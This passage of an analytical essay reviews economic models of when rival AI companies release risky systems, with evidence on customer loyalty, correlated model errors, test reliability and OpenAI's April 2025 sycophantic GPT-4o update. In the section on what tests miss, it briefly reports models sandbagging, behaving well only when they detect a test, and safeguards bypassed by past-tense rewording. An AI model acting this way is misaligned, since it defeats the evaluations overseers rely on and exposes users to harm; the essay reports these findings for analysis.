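| Outcome | Both wait | Both race |

In the first market, a firm that released alone would lose 0.012, while its rival would earn 0.152 by watching. Waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither firm releases, and their combined profit is 0.109 instead of the 0.14 they would have earned if both had released early. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one behind a race, except that it leads both firms to wait. Choi and colleagues call the outcome insufficient entry.

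In the second market, the test is so good that a rival's release reveals little more, and the customers are worth more than the liability. Both firms release early and together earn 0.41, compared with 0.418 if they had waited. Racing costs them 2 per cent of their combined profit, whereas waiting in the first market costs 22 per cent.

If β is 0.75 and the risk λ is between 0.545 and 0.585, exactly one firm releases early. This doesn't reduce combined profit, since a second release would reveal nothing new, but the firms must still settle who goes first. At λ = 0.57, the first firm earns 0.118 and the second earns 0.172. If neither can secure the second role, then in the only symmetric equilibrium each firm releases early with a probability of about 51 per cent, so both wait nearly a quarter of the time. Hendricks and Kovenock thought that the drilling record off Texas and Louisiana showed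 this kind of failure to coordinate.

These results can hold even when a catastrophe is unlikely. When the two systems are equally risky, the firms' behaviour depends only on the ratio of expected liability to expected profit, λL/(1−λ). A risk of 5 per cent with a liability of 31 gives the same ratio as a risk of 62 per cent with a liability of 1. With the same test, both firms again wait, and together they earn 0.27 instead of 0.35.

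### How much depends on private test results

The argument that the firms wait too long is weaker than it looks, because the joint-profit benchmark is calculated without pooling their test results. In the market with λ = 0.62 and β = 0.75, an owner who pooled the results would earn 0.341 by waiting, more than twice the 0.14 from releasing early. Even if the two tests always missed the same faults, the owner would earn 0.225 by waiting, still more than by releasing early.

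So the rivals are right to wait, but they earn little from it because either may release a system the other already knows to be unsafe. Sharing test results would help them far more than releasing earlier.

With β = 0.75, an owner who pooled the results of two independent tests would release early only at risks below 0.516. Both rivals release early at risks up to 0.545, and one of them does so at risks up to 0.585. By this standard, they sometimes release too early but never wait too long. With L = δ = 1, they never wait too long at any test precision the analysis covers. If the tests missed the same faults, the rivals would still sometimes wait too long, but with β = 0.75 only at risks between about 0.557 and 0.571.

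But firms may have good reasons to keep their results private. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can publish proof of a dangerous capability. Publishing helps outsiders defend themselves. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a competitor may infer that the laboratory has made progress and speed up in response. An advanced laboratory has more to lose from this, so it withholds its proof more often.

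Suppose 60 per cent of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories, and a competitor speeds up after a warning only if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the warning came from one. Any laboratory gains 2 from publishing a finding, minus a cost drawn uniformly between 0 and 5. If the competitor speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. In equilibrium, the competitor speeds up after half of all warnings, advanced laboratories publish 20 per cent of their findings, and the others publish 30 per cent. Ding also finds that, as long as the competitor responds only some of the time, subsidising publication produces more warnings and makes the competitor more likely to speed up after each one.

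A competitor may also doubt the warning itself. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two laboratories receive private evidence of danger, and each may suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to slow its rival down.

The outcome of a release may also be private. Choi and colleagues assume that everyone learns whether an early system was safe, which is reasonable for a catastrophe but less so for a near miss. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) finds that players experiment more when they can't see each other's results, partly because a player may keep experimenting to hide its lack of success and encourage the other to continue. An AI company that could conceal early failures would give its rivals less information to free-ride on.

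### When the risks are only partly related

If the correlation ρ is between 0 and 1, a waiting firm has to weigh its own test result against what happened to its rival. Suppose λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, the rival's system has caused a catastrophe, and the firm's own system has passed its test. When L = 1, release is worthwhile if the probability that the firm's system is unsafe is below 50 per cent. At ρ = 0.3 that probability is 34 per cent, so the firm releases the system. At ρ = 0.8 it is 70 per cent, so the firm does not. The decision changes at about ρ = 0.58.

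A firm that would release after a clean test even if its rival's system had failed learns nothing useful by letting the rival go first. Firms therefore free-ride on each other's information only if their systems are similar enough, given the quality of the test, that a rival's failure would stop a firm from releasing despite its own clean result. If the systems are less similar, a rival's early release makes a firm more eager to release early too, as it does when the test is perfect.

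Choi and colleagues map the outcomes for L = δ = 1. The immediate payoff is then negative only if λ is above one half. They also assume that the test is good enough for two firms that have both waited to release after a clean result and not otherwise. The map has three areas, which they call regimes:

- If k is above λ/(2−2λ), a race to the bottom can arise. Since k is less than 1, this requires λ to be below 2/3.
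- If k is below λ/(2−2λ) and λ is below about 0.73, insufficient early release can arise.
- If λ is above about 0.73, competition causes no distortion.

The dividing line rises steeply with risk.

| Risk λ | First-mover share k above which a race can arise |
|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 0.70 | None |

The line is the cutoff λFOMO from the case of identical risks, solved for k. If its rival has released an identical system, a firm prefers to release too above the line and to hold back below it. The two limits on λ are the points where firms break even if both release early. The limit is 2/3 if their risks are identical and about 0.73 if the risks are unrelated, because at least one system is then more likely to be safe. Beyond 0.73, early release loses money whatever the correlation, so both the rivals and the owner prefer to wait for the test.

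A regime on the map means that a distortion occurs for some combinations of test precision and correlation, not necessarily in every market in that area. The map also leaves out races that depend on expectations because, in drawing it, Choi and colleagues assume that firms with two possible equilibria reach the more profitable one. Without this assumption, races become possible over a much wider area.

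The market with λ = 0.62 and k = 0.6 can have either distortion. It lies in the regime of insufficient early release, and with identical risks and β = 0.75, both firms wait even though releasing early would earn them more. With ρ = 0.4 and β = 0.81, the same market has a fear-of-missing-out race. Each firm earns 0.141 if both release early and 0.152 if both wait, and both outcomes are equilibria.

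### What moves a market from one distortion to the other

A larger first-mover share, k, favours racing because it raises the pre-emption gain but not the firms' combined profit. With identical risks and β = 0.95, raising k from 0.6 to 0.9 widens the range of risks at which both firms race whatever they expect, from 0.526–0.536 to 0.526–0.595. A large enough increase in k can turn a market where firms wait too long into one where they race if λ is below 2/3, but not if it is above 2/3.

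Greater risk has the opposite effect. As λ rises with k fixed, a market moves from the race regime to insufficient early release and then to no distortion.

More correlation generally enlarges whichever distortion is present. In the race regime, it raises the value of a head start, as it does with a perfect test. It also makes early release less attractive to a single owner of both systems, because the second system reveals less beyond what the first has already shown. Both effects widen the gap between what the rivals do and what would maximise their combined profit.

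When there is too little early release, more correlation makes a rival's release a better safety test. In the market with λ = 0.62, k = 0.6 and β = 0.75, two firms that expect each other to release early will both do so if the correlation is below about 0.65. Above that, each would rather watch, and neither releases early. But more correlation also makes early release less profitable for the two firms together, so waiting may eventually maximise their combined profit. In that case the firms still wait, but no longer too long by this benchmark.

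Better tests do not have a consistent effect. The table shows two markets with identical risks and L = δ = 1, starting from tests good enough for the analysis to apply.

| | λ = 0.57, k = 0.6 | λ = 0.55, k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker tests | Below 0.81, one firm releases and no combined profit is lost | Below 0.90, both release, which maximises combined profit |
| Intermediate tests | From 0.81 to 0.87, neither releases, though both would gain if both did | From 0.90 to 0.98, both release, though both would gain if both waited |
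| Stronger tests | Above 0.87, neither releases, which maximises combined profit | Above 0.98, both release only if they expect each other to |

A better test makes waiting more attractive to each firm and to the two firms together, but at different rates. In the first market, each firm stops releasing early at a precision of 0.81, although early release remains best for the pair up to 0.87, so between those points the firms release too late. In the second market, waiting becomes best for the pair at 0.90, but the prospect of extra customers keeps each firm releasing early until 0.98, so between those points they release too soon. If the first-mover advantage is large enough for the level of risk, the firms release early however good the tests are, and better tests only make a race more likely. For this to hold whatever the correlation, the first firm's share must be above about 0.58 at a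 risk of 0.51, 0.67 at a risk of 0.52 and 0.99 at a risk of 0.55.

An improvement in testing from 0.85 to 0.95 would therefore leave the release dates in the second market unchanged but make them premature. Thijssen and colleagues also found that better information can do harm, for a different reason. Firms that already know a good deal have less to gain from watching the first investor, so they are more likely to invest at the same time and both lose their money if the project is bad. *Impact of Bayesian learning and externalities on strategic investment* (2016) finds that faster learning from the first firm's results can hasten the first investment, although one would expect it to prolong the wait.

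### Waiting for a rival to fail

A firm may also wait when it has nothing to learn from its rival. If the risks are unrelated and λ is above one half, a rival that releases early will probably cause a catastrophe and leave the market. The firm that waited can then serve every customer. Choi and colleagues describe this as free-riding on the rival's exit.

This matters only when the first-mover advantage is weak. Suppose that ρ = 0, λ = 0.6, β = 0.81 and k = 0.51, with L = δ = 1. If its rival releases early, a firm earns 0.220 by also releasing early and 0.228 by waiting. If its rival waits, the firm earns 0.099 by releasing early and 0.213 by waiting. Both firms therefore wait and earn 0.425 together, although they would earn 0.44 if both released early.

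The loss is small, and in this market it occurs only for tests with a precision between about 0.79 and 0.82. But unlike the waiting that comes from identical risks, it doesn't depend on keeping test results private, because one firm's result contains no information about the other's system. It does require failure to be likely, since few firms would delay a release in the hope of inheriting the market if only one system in twenty were unsafe.

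Evidence from drug development suggests that companies treat a rival's failure mainly as a warning. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, examined how companies with mid-stage clinical trials between 1997 and 2014 reacted when a competitor abandoned a project. If the failed drug used the same technology, companies became 23 per cent more likely to end their own project. If it also targeted the same disease, the rate more than doubled, even though a competitor had just left the market. The failure of a drug that targeted the same disease with a different technology had no effect on average. It encouraged companies to continue only where there were few competitors, which is closer to the two-firm case in the model.

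These companies had already started their trials, so Krieger's results show that they learned from each other's failures, not that they waited for them. Krieger thinks patents and the high cost of trials give drug companies very little reason to wait, so firms can pay close attention to a rival's failures and still race.

### When competition also lowers prices

Price competition can make a race more likely when tests are imperfect. For example, with λ = 0.55, k = 0.7, ρ = 0.9 and no price competition, the firms race whatever they expect if test precision is between 0.905 and 0.972. Each 1 per cent that price competition takes off the profit per customer lowers the bottom of this range by about 0.45 percentage points and the top by about 0.16, so the range widens.

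Choi and colleagues find that firms wait too long over a narrower range of test precisions, but now also do so when their systems are less alike, because a firm has less to gain by joining a rival that has already released. Fear-of-missing-out races become rarer for the same reason.

### Unequal firms and longer waits

Two identical firms can end up waiting for each other where unequal firms would not. In the market with λ = 0.62, β = 0.75, k = 0.6 and identical risks, both firms wait when each has a liability of 1. If one had a liability of only 0.8, it would earn 0.112 by releasing alone and 0.082 by waiting with its rival, so it would release first. The other would still prefer to wait. The firm that releases the technology to the public first is then the one that would pay less if it went wrong. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies differ in their approach to safety but leave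 these differences out of the model.

The limit of two periods also shapes the results, because firms that both wait can delay by only one period before each releases or gives up. With more time, a war of attrition could last much longer. Margaria (2020), in *Learning and payoff externalities in an investment game*, studies two firms that learn privately about their projects and each prefer to move second. They enter a war of attrition whatever the correlation between the projects, and when one finally invests, the other invests at the same moment.

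More time also gives firms ways to stop waiting for each other. Bolton and Harris (1999) identified an "encouragement effect", in which a player experiments now because good results will persuade others to experiment later. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) describes a setting in which this effect disappears. According to *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019), players can also sometimes eliminate free-riding completely by threatening to all stop experimenting if one of them shirks. The threat may only partly work when information comes from rare but very informative events, such as a catastrophe.

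With only two dates, a firm also can't build up a hidden lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows for a delay between internal development and release. The longer the delay, the further ahead a firm can get before its rival can respond, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement to hold back. So a firm that seems to be waiting for its rival may still be racing internally.

Finally, Choi and colleagues take the danger of each system and the quality of each test as given, and they name investment in safety as the next thing to study. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* includes this choice by having companies divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model of release dates, a firm's incentive to invest in testing would depend on what it expected its rival to do. If two firms had identical systems and one expected the other to release first, it would have no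 reason to run its own test, because it would soon learn from the release how dangerous its own system was. If the rival then waited instead, both firms would enter the second period knowing less than they could have.

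## How strong these conditions are in today's AI market

Whether competition speeds up or delays the release of AI systems depends on how many customers an early firm keeps, how similar rival systems are and how much testing reveals. Choi and colleagues explain why each factor matters in AI but do not estimate any of them. Other researchers have collected data on how customers choose AI models, how often different models make the same mistakes and what tests miss. They were not trying to measure the quantities in the model of release dates, so their results need some interpretation before they can be applied to it.

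### What a firm gains by releasing first

Choi and colleagues give four reasons why the first-mover advantage, k, might be large. People's prompts and corrections help a developer improve its model, especially on unusual requests, and the better model attracts more people. Switching becomes harder once an assistant has learned a person's habits. A laboratory can also use a good model to help develop the next one. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) describes this as a possible route to lasting dominance. Finally, the market may support fewer and fewer developers as training costs rise. These costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

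AI-assisted research and high training costs do not by themselves reward early release. A laboratory can use its best model to write code for the next one without selling it, and Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies already have more capable systems in-house than the public can use. High training costs protect any company that can raise the money, even one that arrives late. These forces may determine who dominates the industry, but they increase k only if early customers provide the revenue or investment that pays for the next model.

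User data and switching costs depend on release, since a firm gets neither without customers. The value of this data is disputed. According to Choi and colleagues' summary, Hagiu and Wright (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy* that the advantage is weaker if rivals can obtain the same data or if more data soon stops improving the model. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a think-tank paper, argues that developers can already buy training data or get it from open sources. That answers the fear that new firms cannot enter the market at all, but a late rival can buy an early firm's conversations with its users only if that firm sells them.

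### How long a lead lasts

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies how businesses buy access to language models. It uses public statistics from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, and records from Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each remained the most capable model for about a year. From about April 2024, the lead changed more often and by smaller margins.

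Market shares also changed quickly. The most used model on OpenRouter typically kept first place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December 2025 held only 20 per cent of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually offered the best performance at its price for only a few months.

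In the theoretical model, a lead of a few months could be too short to cause a race. Suppose each period lasts a year, and the early firm keeps 90 per cent of the customers for some months after its rival arrives, after which the two firms share the market equally. The early firm's average share over the year is k. The table applies this to the earlier example of a rare but costly failure, with a 5 per cent risk, a liability of 25 and an expected first-period loss of 0.30. The risk correlation is 0.5 and the test is perfect.

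| Time for which the early firm keeps 90 per cent | Average share k | Pre-emption gain Ep | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.60 | 0.093 | Both wait |
| 6 months | 0.70 | 0.185 | Depends on expectations |
| 12 months | 0.90 | 0.371 | Both race |

A race becomes possible when the lead lasts about five months, and early release becomes a dominant strategy when it lasts nearly ten. With a risk of 55 per cent and a liability of 1, these thresholds fall slightly, to about four and a half months and nine months. The initial lead of 90 per cent is only an assumption, and a smaller one would have to last longer to have the same effect.

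However, the turnover on OpenRouter probably makes k look smaller than it is. Leaders there lose their position largely because other companies release better models. They might have kept those customers if the new models had only been equally good, as the theoretical model assumes the late rival's product is.

AI models are also replaced so quickly that a four-month test can use up much of a model's commercial life. In the theoretical model, this corresponds to a low weight on the future (δ), which makes a race less likely.

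### Customers who stay

Individual customers' choices seem more stable than the rankings. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in any given month. The share using several grew from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to 50 per cent in mid-2025, but most of those firms still gave more than 90 per cent of their business to one model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses licensed OpenRouter records that follow individual users, and reports that four of Demirer and colleagues' main findings change with this finer data. It found even less mixing, with only 35.8 per cent of applications using two or more models in the latest month and the median application using one model for everything.

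A firm that uses one model at a time isn't necessarily loyal to the model's developer, since it could replace that model every few months. Anthropic's Sonnet releases are better evidence of loyalty. According to Demirer and colleagues, new versions of Sonnet took customers mainly from older versions and had little effect on other companies' models. An AI company may therefore keep its customers for much longer than any of its models stays popular.

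*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to direct evidence of a first-mover advantage. The researchers analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and found that some groups of early users stayed with a model far longer than people who joined later. This pattern, which they call the "Glass Slipper" effect, suggests that the first model to meet a particular need keeps the users who had that need, though early users may also differ from later ones in ways unrelated to timing. The study comes from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which both have a commercial interest in the AI industry.

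Customers also stay with closed models, which only their makers and chosen partners can run, even though much cheaper alternatives exist. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models on prominent benchmarks. Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of similar measured ability, but Demirer and colleagues found that they consistently had less than 30 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter. Reputation, privacy, customer support and quality differences that benchmarks miss may explain some of this.

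OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, and its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, so the first-mover advantage in consumer chatbots may be larger than it appears in these data. The OECD notes that market-share data are hard to obtain.

The price of a given quality of model is falling, which should reduce the value of a head start, but a company that keeps replacing its models can still charge about as much as before. Demirer and colleagues calculate that the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models in general fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. But the average price that customers paid per token hardly changed, because they moved to better models. Makers of closed models rarely cut their prices, and they often launch a new version at the price of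 the old one.

### Whether systems fail together

If rival systems tend to be safe or unsafe together, both a head start and watching a rival go first are worth more. The best evidence on how similar AI systems are comes from their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

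| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer if models picked at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs that agreed more often than this | 97.5% | 100% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues estimate that this rises to about 74 per cent if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8 per cent of the questions that both got wrong,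 although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

The most capable models, which compete most directly with each other, may therefore also be the most alike. Part of the pattern could have a harmless cause, because when the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong.

Separate companies might end up with similar models for several reasons. They train on much of the same public text, and most use the same basic design, the transformer. A company can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, a method called distillation, and so copy some of its mistakes. Many products run on the same underlying model, so a fault in that model affects all of them.

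Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had failed, and measured how often the models failed in the same way. The risk correlation, ρ, concerns how often two systems fail together, so an agreement rate of 60 per cent does not mean that ρ is 0.6.

Their second experiment comes closer to measuring joint failure. They had 20 models judge how well 60 CVs fitted 30 jobs, then simulated up to 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants were rejected by all 20 firms, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every shared rejection was a mistake.

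For a model's mistakes to cause a catastrophe, the model must also be capable of something dangerous, and its safeguards must fail. Bengio and colleagues report that developers' safeguards vary widely, which should make joint failures less likely. But in 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and they added safeguards before release. So similar dangers can arise at several companies at about the same time, though nobody knows whether the safeguards would also fail together.

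So the correlation is probably above zero, but we can only guess its size. When failure is rare and costly, even a weak correlation can give a firm a reason to watch its rival. Suppose again that the risk is 5 per cent and the liability is 25, with a test that catches eight unsafe systems in ten. If a rival's system has caused a catastrophe, a firm whose own system has passed its test should still hold back when ρ is above about 0.12. In the earlier example with a risk of 60 per cent and a liability of 1, the threshold was about 0.58.

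### What tests miss

Shared mistakes can also weaken tests, because researchers often use one language model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked mistakes they shared as correct. If two rival firms use similar models as graders, their tests may well miss the same faults, and the firms would gain less by sharing their results.

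Nobody has measured test precision, β, for dangerous faults in AI systems. Researchers would need to know how many unsafe systems the tests caught and how many they missed, and companies keep much of this information private. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how a model performs in tests before release and how it behaves afterwards.

Many tests do not measure what they are meant to. Models can often use shortcuts to find the right answer in multiple-choice tests, and researchers cannot safely test some weapons skills by having a model use them. In experiments, models have also performed worse in tests than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so tests may be least reliable for a system that behaves well only when it detects a test.

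Good test results also do not guarantee good behaviour with real users. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

Finally, testers cannot anticipate every way a system might fail. Researchers have bypassed models' safeguards just by rewriting a harmful request in the past tense. A company might therefore have a high β for faults it already knows about and a β close to zero for faults it has not thought to look for.

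### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, had a fault of the second kind. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. This update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data.

One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward used to train the model. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers to good ones. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In this case, the user data that is supposed to give an early firm its advantage helped make the product worse.

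The update did well in automated tests of behaviour and in a trial with a small group of users. It also went through safety tests, which could block a launch but focused mainly on harm by malicious users. Experienced staff tried the model too, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy for some time but had not told these testers to look for it, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style.

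OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update because it had scored well, despite the unease of a few experts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. OpenAI first reduced much of the harm by changing the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and then restored the previous version. The company then started adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

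The theoretical model does not allow for a result as ambiguous as OpenAI's, which combined mostly reassuring scores with one vague warning that was easy to overrule. The trial with a small group of users was itself a limited early release, but it did not reveal the fault. It measured success partly by users' thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem.

Full release revealed the fault within three days, much as the theory assumes, but this fault was visible to millions of people in ordinary conversation. A model that occasionally helped someone prepare an attack would leave far fewer traces. Withdrawal also did unusually little harm to OpenAI, which could return to an older version and keep serving its customers. In the theoretical model, a firm with an unsafe system leaves the market to its rival.

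In 2026 OpenAI's tests found serious faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company decided not to release it. But this success and the failure described above provide almost no evidence of how often tests work.

### What a company can take back

Most closed models reach customers through very few companies, which makes them easier to withdraw than open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025 most closed models on OpenRouter had a single provider, usually the company that made them, while 14 open-weight models each had at least ten. To withdraw one of those 14, its maker would have to persuade every provider to stop offering it, and private copies would remain in use.

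Withdrawing a hosted model may not undo all the effects of releasing it. Bengio and colleagues point out that fixing a model after release can disrupt the businesses that depend on it, which gives its developer a reason to hesitate. If another developer has trained a model on its answers, withdrawing the original doesn't remove the imitation. Publishing the weights gives up much more control. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer is less likely to notice because it cannot easily monitor how people use the model.

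Publishing a system's weights can create a race where hosting it would not. Suppose two firms have identical systems with a risk of 40 per cent and L = δ = 1. Each firm's tests catch nine in ten unsafe systems, and both firms' tests miss the same faults. If the firms host their systems, early release is profitable from the start, but a single owner would also release early, so there is no race. If they publish the weights, early release is worth less because they cannot withdraw an unsafe system.

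| Open-weight release, each firm's profit | k = 0.6 | k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both release early | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both wait | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Firm releases early, rival waits | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Firm waits, rival releases early | 0.24 | 0.06 |

A single owner would wait in both cases. The rivals also wait when k = 0.6, but when k = 0.9, each earns more by releasing early, regardless of what the other does. Both therefore publish their weights early and earn less than if both had waited. So for published weights, the size of the first-mover advantage matters at levels of risk that would not distort release dates for hosted systems.

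### Which outcome the evidence fits

Reversibility is the only quantity in the model that is known before release. Researchers can only infer k from the measured turnover of leading models, and ρ from the measured similarity of their mistakes. The precision of tests for dangerous faults, the chance that a system is unsafe, and the liability its maker would bear are all guesses.

For identical hosted systems with δ = 1, the outcome depends on expected liability divided by expected profit, λL/(1−λ). If the ratio is below 1, the firms release at once, and so would a single owner. If it is above 2, early release loses money even over both periods. A race can arise only for some ratios between 1 and 2, and only if tests are good enough to make waiting worthwhile for the two firms together.

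| First-mover share k | Ratio at which a race can arise | Test precision needed, results kept private | Test precision needed, results pooled and tests miss the same faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Between 1 and 1.2 | Above 0.91 | Above 0.83 |
| 0.7 | Between 1 and 1.4 | Above 0.85 | Above 0.71 |
| 0.9 | Between 1 and 1.8 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.56 |

Ordinary chatbot updates probably have a ratio below 1. Most faults do the company little harm, and it can withdraw the update. Bengio and colleagues also note that many harms from AI fall on outsiders and that legal liability for them remains unclear. If the ratio is below 1, competition would not be the reason for an early release.

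The conditions are different for a system that could cause a disaster large enough to threaten its maker's own profits. If leads last only a few months, k may be about 0.6 or 0.7. The range for a race is then narrow, and a race requires better tests than companies may have for unfamiliar dangers. In that case, the evidence fits mutual waiting, or a race driven by the fear of missing out, better than a race in which early release is a dominant strategy. But if customers are as loyal to companies as they appear to be from the Sonnet figures, k could be much higher and the range for a race much wider.

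Companies also base their decisions on the lead they expect, which may differ from the leads of 2024 and 2025. A company that believes its next release will win the customers and money it needs for lasting dominance will act as if k were close to 1, even if every previous leader lost its place within months.

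## Racing when one disaster would ruin every firm

In the two-period model of Choi and colleagues, a catastrophe hurts only the firm whose system caused it. But some dangers, such as losing control of a highly capable system, could put every AI company out of business.

If one disaster would end every firm's profits, a firm that takes a risk also risks its rivals' profits. Suppose two firms each expect future profits worth 100. One of them can take a step that adds 3 to its own profits and takes 2 from its rival's, but also raises the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points. The added danger lowers each firm's expected profits by about 2. The firm still gains about 1 overall, so it takes the step. Its rival loses about 4, which leaves the two firms together worse off by about 3, so an owner of both would refuse. The firm acting alone counts only half of the expected loss from the added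 danger, and one of three equal firms would count only a third.

A competitor may ignore the cost of ruin altogether. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at all mental tasks. If the rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system, a state faces the same expected cost of ruin whether it deploys or waits. That cost then doesn't affect its decision, and the state may deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so. This assumes that the rival will deploy regardless. If one side's restraint led the other to hold back too, it would reduce the danger, and the cost of ruin would matter again.

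### How far two firms go before stopping

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when one firm's restraint leads the other to hold back too. Their firms choose how far to develop a technology, not when to release it. Both advance at the same speed, and each can stop at any time but cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development carries a hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs if it has not occurred yet. The hazard depends only on how far the more advanced firm has got, and it ends when both firms stop. They then keep earning profits from what they have built.

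A firm that develops for another month raises its profit in every later month, but it risks losing everything. If its rival has already stopped, the firm should keep developing as long as the percentage gain in profit is larger than that month's chance of disaster. For example, it should accept a 2 per cent risk for a permanent 3 per cent rise in profit, but not for a 1 per cent rise.

Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to derive two limits on how far the more advanced firm can go in equilibrium, provided that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. The lower limit is where a monopolist, their term for a firm whose rival never developed anything, would stop. They assume that a rival's progress never reduces a firm's percentage gain from further development, so the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist.

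The upper limit is the point where a hypothetical firm would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. This firm expects every advance to put it further ahead, so it overestimates the profit from continuing. Once this firm would stop, the real firms stop too. Each knows that its rival would see it stop and would not want to continue alone, so it can end the danger by stopping.

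The next table uses an example from the paper, in which two firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with their technology. Each firm develops one unit of technology per period. The first row adds a case in which one owner controls both firms.

| Who decides when to stop | Technology reached | Chance of disaster before then |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of both firms | 1.01 | 22% |
| Monopolist facing an undeveloped rival (lower limit) | 1.91 | 44% |
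| Firm that expects its rival to stop (upper limit) | 3.47 | 78% |

The monopolist differs from the single owner of earlier sections because it still gains by taking market share from its undeveloped rival and ignores what the rival loses. An owner of both firms gains nothing from moving customers between them, so in this example it stops much earlier. Two competing firms would go beyond the owner's stopping point even if they stopped at the lower limit. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this example, both firms continue to the upper limit.

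### What firms can see and whom they trust

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be "very hard" to reach. With immediate and perfect information, the firms in the model do not need an agreement to stop at the upper limit, because each would respond if the other stopped. In practice, a company may not learn for some time that a rival has stopped, and it may doubt that the rival would stop if it stopped first.

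Fudenberg and Koh add a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. In their main example, a firm's own development raises its profit at a rate of 50 per cent a period, and its rival's development lowers it at a rate of 25 per cent. The firm discounts future profits at 10 per cent. The hazard is 1 per period, or about a 63 per cent chance of disaster in each period of racing. The table shows what several outcomes are worth to one firm, in multiples of its current profit per period, when the average delay is two periods.

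| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10.00 |
| The rival has stopped, and the firm races until it learns this | 5.45 |
| The firm stops, and the rival follows when it learns this | 3.24 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 |
| The firm stops, but the rival never does | 0.74 |

If the rival will race until it learns that the firm has stopped, the firm does better to stop than to race forever, provided the news takes no more than 15 periods to arrive on average. At that limit, the news has only a 6 per cent chance of arriving before a disaster, but racing is worth so little that even this chance justifies stopping. With longer delays, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. The limit is shorter when the race is less dangerous, falling to seven periods at a hazard of 0.6.

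Faster news rules out endless racing, but each firm still prefers to stop second, because it can get ahead before it hears that its rival has stopped. The firms may therefore race past the upper limit, each hoping the other will stop first. This is a war of attrition like the ones in which firms wait for a rival to release, except that both firms keep racing while they wait. If news travels fast enough, a firm gains little by holding out, so the expected overshoot is small.

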